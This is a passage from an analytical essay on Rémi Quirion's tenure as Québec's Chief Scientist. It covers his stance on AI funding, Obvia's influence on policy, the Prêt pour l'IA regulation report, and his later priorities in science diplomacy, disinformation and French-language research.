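The criticism is partly a defence of the kind of funding Quirion managed. The critics calculated that IVADO, IVADO Labs, Mila and Scale AI received just over C$80 million from Québec in 2019. That was about C$20 million more than the whole budget of the FRQ's fund for natural sciences and engineering, which had to serve every field. Quirion had good reason to object that the government was bypassing his agency and its peer-review committees with so much research money.

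Quirion publicly welcomed the 2019 budget. In an interview for *CAQ delivers "pragmatic" inaugural Budget with a focus on artificial intelligence* (Henderson, 2019), he called its science and innovation measures "pragmatic" and consistent with two years of discussions. The budget gave C$100 million at once to IVADO Labs, Mila, Scale AI and Prompt, a group that connects universities with companies. The rest of the C$329.3 million was for business adoption, computing power, recruitment, training and supporting technologies. Quirion said that Bengio "will use a lot of it". He came closest to criticism when he said that most AI funding was for applied research and not necessarily for "the new algorithms of tomorrow".

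In *Maintien des budgets en recherche* (2019), Acfas, the main association of French-speaking researchers in Québec, welcomed the investment but reminded the government to keep public research funding balanced.

Quirion gave his interview more than a year before Colleret and Gingras published their criticism. He said that Québec's yearly spending "wouldn't last a month at Google" and concluded that governments and industry had to keep investing to stay at the forefront. Colleret and Gingras started from the same imbalance but drew the opposite conclusion. They wrote that Québec produces about 1 per cent of the world's scientific publications and should make sure it can use the other 99 per cent. That requires competence in many fields more than a lead in one. Quirion's argument sets no limit on spending, because Google can always spend more, but Colleret and Gingras give too little weight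 to the unusual head start Montréal had in 2017.

This evidence does not show that Quirion gave self-interested advice, but it does support the charge of repeating promises to some extent. One of his Liège slides described AI as "world leadership for Québec", and he gave Bengio a platform before legislators without, as far as his own report shows, inviting anyone who doubted the investment. However, his agency helped fund the research centre where both critics worked. That is slight evidence against the fear that researchers will not attack policies their funder supports, although these two left Quirion out of their criticism.

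### Whether Obvia changed policy or lent legitimacy

In the same interview, Quirion said that the province's AI investments also covered social impact, with guidance from Obvia. Henderson's breakdown of the C$329.3 million does not list an amount for it. The government has also mentioned the observatory when defending AI spending. In CNW's *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle*, which announces C$8 million for IVADO, it cites its support for Obvia and CEIMIA as part of its active role in responsible AI.

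Legitimacy cannot be the full explanation, because the government promised much of the money months before Obvia existed, including the funding for the cluster in 2017 and C$60 million for Scale AI in March 2018. An observatory can also help a minister deflect criticism and still do honest work.

The best evidence that Obvia influenced policy would be a decision that required someone to give something up, such as a ministry dropping an AI project or attaching a condition to a grant after Obvia recommended it. Internal memos or interviews with civil servants could show whether the advice made the difference. Québec adopted principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies in June 2024 and replaced them in December 2025, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02* (2025). A researcher could also look for signs of influence by comparing the two versions with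 what Obvia proposed between those dates.

The Québec government's *Mesures clés 2024–2026*, a plan for AI in the public service, does not directly credit Obvia. It attributes its measures to the needs of public bodies, a report by Québec's innovation council and good practice elsewhere. Obvia's researchers may have influenced the plan through the council's report, so searching the plan for Obvia's name would not settle whether they did.

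If officials kept citing Obvia in funding announcements but its recommendations were not acted on, that would suggest its role is to lend legitimacy. In July 2026 Obvia sent Québec's ombudsman a brief on AI in public services. This is a good case to follow because anyone can check whether the ombudsman takes up the recommendations and whether ministries then comply.

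## His priorities after generative AI arrived

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, early in Quirion's third term. It brought generative AI, which produces text, images or code, into wide public use. Over the next three and a half years, Quirion spoke often about the place of science in public life but much less about generative AI.

### His answer about ChatGPT

His clearest remarks are in University Affairs' *I shaped this role as I went along*, an interview about his departure. The interview is undated, but in it Quirion mentioned a trip to the Basque Country the following week. The Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Divulgation des renseignements relatifs aux dépenses* (2026), a record of senior officials' travel, lists that trip as starting on 20 June 2025.

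When the interviewer asked what the Chief Scientist's role should look like in 10 or 15 years, Quirion replied that "AI tools like ChatGPT should be integrated". He already found them useful for basic information on unfamiliar subjects, as long as someone checked it. But he thought human connection remained essential for keeping the trust of elected officials, and that "AI can't replace that".

This fits his earlier emphasis on quick answers, since a chatbot can brief an adviser in minutes. However, advisers are worst at spotting errors in subjects they don't know, so they would still need to call a specialist. Quirion's point about trust concerns whom politicians will listen to, so more capable software would not refute it. He did not discuss what happens if a minister asks the chatbot directly and calls the adviser later or not at all.

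The 2023-2024 report of the Chief Scientist of Québec mentions two earlier occasions when Quirion discussed AI. In October 2023, at the Science and Technology in Society Forum, a yearly meeting of leaders in Kyoto, he spoke about the good and bad sides of AI in education and research, which the report does not list. He also met Québec's deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run the ministries, to discuss "access to government data in the age of digital technology and AI", which was of obvious interest to researchers funded by his agency.

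### What his annual reports can show

Four of Quirion's annual reports suggest how far AI had receded among his public themes by the end of his tenure:

| Report | AI in the report |
|---|---|
| 2017-2018 | Quirion calls AI "without a doubt" the topic of the year |
| 2018-2019 | He announces the creation of Obvia |
| 2023-2024 | No mention in his foreword, but a paragraph later on and the Kyoto panel |
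| 2024-2025 | No mention in his foreword; a student consultation and webinars for civil servants |

In the 2023-2024 paragraph, Quirion wrote that AI had "received a great deal of attention" that year and that Québec had earned international renown in the field. The following report has briefer mentions of AI. In October 2024, the FRQ's student committee asked young researchers at a conference in Sherbrooke how they saw the use of AI in research. Quirion's office also organised webinars with the Secrétariat du Conseil du Trésor on AI, climate change and disinformation.

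A change of format may explain part of the drop between the last two reports. Quirion's paragraph on AI appeared in a section on the year's context that he wrote in the first person. A year later, the equivalent section was in the third person and covered Québec's research strategy, a new minister, American cuts to science and a change in the FRQ's management. The two signed forewords are easier to compare, and neither mentions AI.

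The four reports also don't cover 2019 to 2023, so they don't show when the change happened. An annual report mostly records what an office did and wanted to publicise, and contains little evidence of what Quirion told ministers in private or how much he worried about AI. Still, in 2018 he chose to present AI as the main subject of the year, and by 2025 he no longer did, although many more people were using it.

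In the tribute *Celebrating Quebec's –and the globe's– chief scientist*, Dufour (2025), a science policy specialist who had worked with Quirion, praised his work on science diplomacy, municipal advice and French in research but did not mention AI.

### The consultation led by the Conseil de l'innovation

By then, another office had taken the lead on regulating AI. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in the development of advanced AI systems. In April, the Québec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec to lead a public reflection on how to regulate AI. The council did not exist when Quirion made his case for AI in 2017 and 2018. According to its *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026), it dates from 2021 and is meant to stimulate innovation in companies and society. Luc Sirois, the Chief Innovator of Québec,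 runs it.

Sirois's team brought together nearly 250 experts to work on six themes, received more than 420 responses to a public questionnaire and held a forum for almost 1,500 people. The final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), went to the economy ministry in January 2024. It made 12 priority recommendations and 25 others.

Their first recommendation was a framework law that would cover both government and business and set rules according to the severity of the risks. It might, for example, give people the right to know when a company or public body is using an AI system to deal with them. The second was an authority, independent of the executive, to enforce the law and draft regulations under it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy argued that the laissez-faire approach of recent years had already caused harm through disinformation, discrimination and surveillance.

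This went well beyond Quirion's 2018 proposals. *Prêt pour l'IA* also has a box that uses King Midas to illustrate the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

Choosing the council meant that a body whose task is to promote innovation was advising on how to restrain it, a drawback that also applied to Quirion's own position. Frantz Saintellemy, who wrote one of the report's two prefaces, was both a member of the council's board and chief executive of the technology company LeddarTech. But the council recommended a binding law and an independent regulator, which counts against the suspicion that it would protect the industry from rules.

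Quirion wrote that he had "contributed to the collective reflection" behind the council's report, *Prêt pour l'IA*. In that passage, he did not describe his contribution or say whether he supported a framework law. Neither preface mentions him.

Quirion had never been in charge of regulation, and he and Sirois advised the same minister, so it would be too simple to say that he lost the AI file to Sirois. Innovation News Network's *Québec's Chief Scientist and the Fonds de recherche du Québec*, a promotional profile of the agency, describes the two men as part of a "trio" with Bicha Ngo, the head of Investissement Québec, the government's investment agency. Quirion was responsible for the research end of a process that led to commercial products. Once companies were selling AI and ministries were using it, it made sense for the government to give the file to an office concerned with innovation.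 That may explain why Quirion said less in public, although he could still have taken a position on the law.

### AI at the research agency

Quirion's agency, the FRQ, remained involved mainly as a funder. Obvia received its second grant in October 2023 and soon afterwards published *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT*, a set of reflections on generative AI, with the FRQ's financial support. The document presents the views of Morin-Bertrand, Castets-Renard and colleagues, who included specialists in law, psychology and industrial relations, not Quirion's.

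The consultation in Sherbrooke dealt with researchers' use of AI in their own work. The student committee that ran it advises both the Chief Scientist and the agency's board, so the results could reach the people who decide how the FRQ treats AI. But the consultation only collected opinions, and the annual report gives neither the results nor a response from Quirion.

### Defending research against the American cuts

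From early 2025, Quirion's most urgent public cause was the damage Donald Trump's administration was doing to American science. He spoke to the Québec news site Pieuvre from Washington after funding freezes and job cuts had begun there. He said that research should have no borders and that politics should not keep researchers from working together. He noted that relations with the United States were now complicated, as those with China and Russia already were. Because the United States was the most important scientific partner of both Québec and Canada, the cuts were bound to affect researchers at home.

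On 19 March he and Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, published *Science under pressure* in the Ottawa newspaper The Hill Times (Nemer and Quirion, 2025). They warned that American budget cuts, layoffs and censorship were likely to have repercussions in Canada. They also saw an opportunity to strengthen the Canadian system, and called for financial support and competitive conditions to bring talented Canadian researchers home.

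The journal Science also invited Quirion to write an editorial on the subject. According to his 2024-2025 report as Scientifique en chef du Québec, he argued that Canada and the United States needed to maintain and strengthen their scientific collaboration because it was an important source of innovation in North America. The report's summary of the editorial does not mention AI.

Defending a partner while recruiting from it creates some tension, though less if the partner has dismissed the recruits. Quirion, who in 2017 had feared losing AI specialists to American cities, now hoped that researchers would come north. He knew that this would cost money. Québec was spending 2.2 per cent of its gross domestic product on research, he told University Affairs, and he wanted it to reach the common target of 3 per cent and compete with South Korea and Switzerland.

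Quirion told the same interviewer that he had thought he knew what he was doing as an adviser, but "now we're all having to relearn how to talk to elected officials". He said that what was happening in the United States could happen in Québec. He worried most that politicians could answer scientific data with their own facts. AI-generated falsehoods could make that problem worse, but he did not make that connection in the interview.

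### Trust and disinformation

Trust had preoccupied him since the pandemic. Early on, the premier asked him what scientists knew about the virus, and Quirion answered, "Nothing." The premier replied that he could not say so at a press conference because people would panic. The exchange shows why Quirion put such weight on personal trust, since an adviser has to be able to admit ignorance to a politician and be believed.

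Each November, the FRQ held a public forum with Montréal's convention centre. The subject was democracy in a time of disinformation in 2023 and trust in science in 2024. Quirion opened the 2024 forum, which drew nearly 300 people. He believed the public trusted researchers but seldom heard from them, and he wanted scientists to learn to communicate as early as their master's degree. The FRQ funded students and researchers to speak to the public and began preparing a guide to disinformation for public officials.

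Quirion became much less active on the social network X, whose direction the Scientifique en chef du Québec report describes as contrary to the FRQ's values. He joined Bluesky, where he had about 750 of his more than 58,000 followers across all accounts. The decision is understandable, but it probably made people who distrusted scientists harder to reach.

His office's webinars treated AI and disinformation as separate themes. *Prêt pour l'IA* links them more clearly, in a box by Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy on the use of AI to cheat in a Slovak election.

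### Science in French

Quirion also made the survival of French as a language of research a priority. In November 2023, he published a letter in Le Devoir urging researchers to celebrate science in French and "roll up their sleeves". The following spring, the FRQ announced a C$10 million network to help Québec's scholarly journals offer free access. In December 2024, on his initiative, the FRQ called for proposals for four new French-language journals: one in health, one in science and engineering, and two interdisciplinary. It already supported about sixty journals in the humanities and social sciences.

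He also co-chaired a French-Québec scientific committee with the mathematician Étienne Ghys of the French Academy of Sciences. The committee studied "discoverability", meaning how easily people come across French-language research online without looking for it specifically.

One of three research chairs on the French language brought AI into this work. According to INRS's *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies* (2024), the Québec government and the FRQ's society and culture fund provided C$1.88 million over five years for the chair, which focuses on French in AI and digital technologies. Roberge, a specialist in digital culture, argued that the dominance of English in AI and on online platforms made French content less visible. His team would study algorithmic bias and help people understand digital tools.

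Quirion praised the three chairs in his 2023-2024 foreword, but he grouped them under the French language and did not mention this one's connection to AI. The chair's approach to AI also differs from that of Quirion's 2018 speeches, which presented AI as a field Québec could lead. Roberge was concerned about how technology built mostly in English, by companies elsewhere, might affect Québec's culture.

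### Science diplomacy and the last missions

Quirion increasingly travelled for science diplomacy, the use of research ties to improve relations between countries and deal with shared problems. In January 2025 the FRQ launched a programme that led to seven research chairs in the subject, which he described as unique in the world.

AI was one of several fields for collaboration that came up on these travels. Quirion visited India in June 2025, and the Fonds de recherche du Québec published his mission report. In it, he listed AI first among six promising areas, ahead of quantum science, the Arctic, green energy, climate change and healthy ageing. India's chief scientific adviser suggested that he send a short paper naming three or four priorities, and gave AI as an example.

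In the same report, Quirion noted an invitation from the French consul general to discuss the next large international meeting on the effects of AI on society, planned for Delhi in February 2026. He recorded no proposal of his own for the meeting. The agency's travel disclosures for that winter list a trip to Bangalore and Geneva from 31 January to 6 February, but no visit to Delhi. According to the forum post *Ouvrir la Science*, he called for open science and an open publishing system at a summit in India on journals that charge neither readers nor authors. On the same trip, four months before his successor took over, he attended a day of reflection organised by Obvia.
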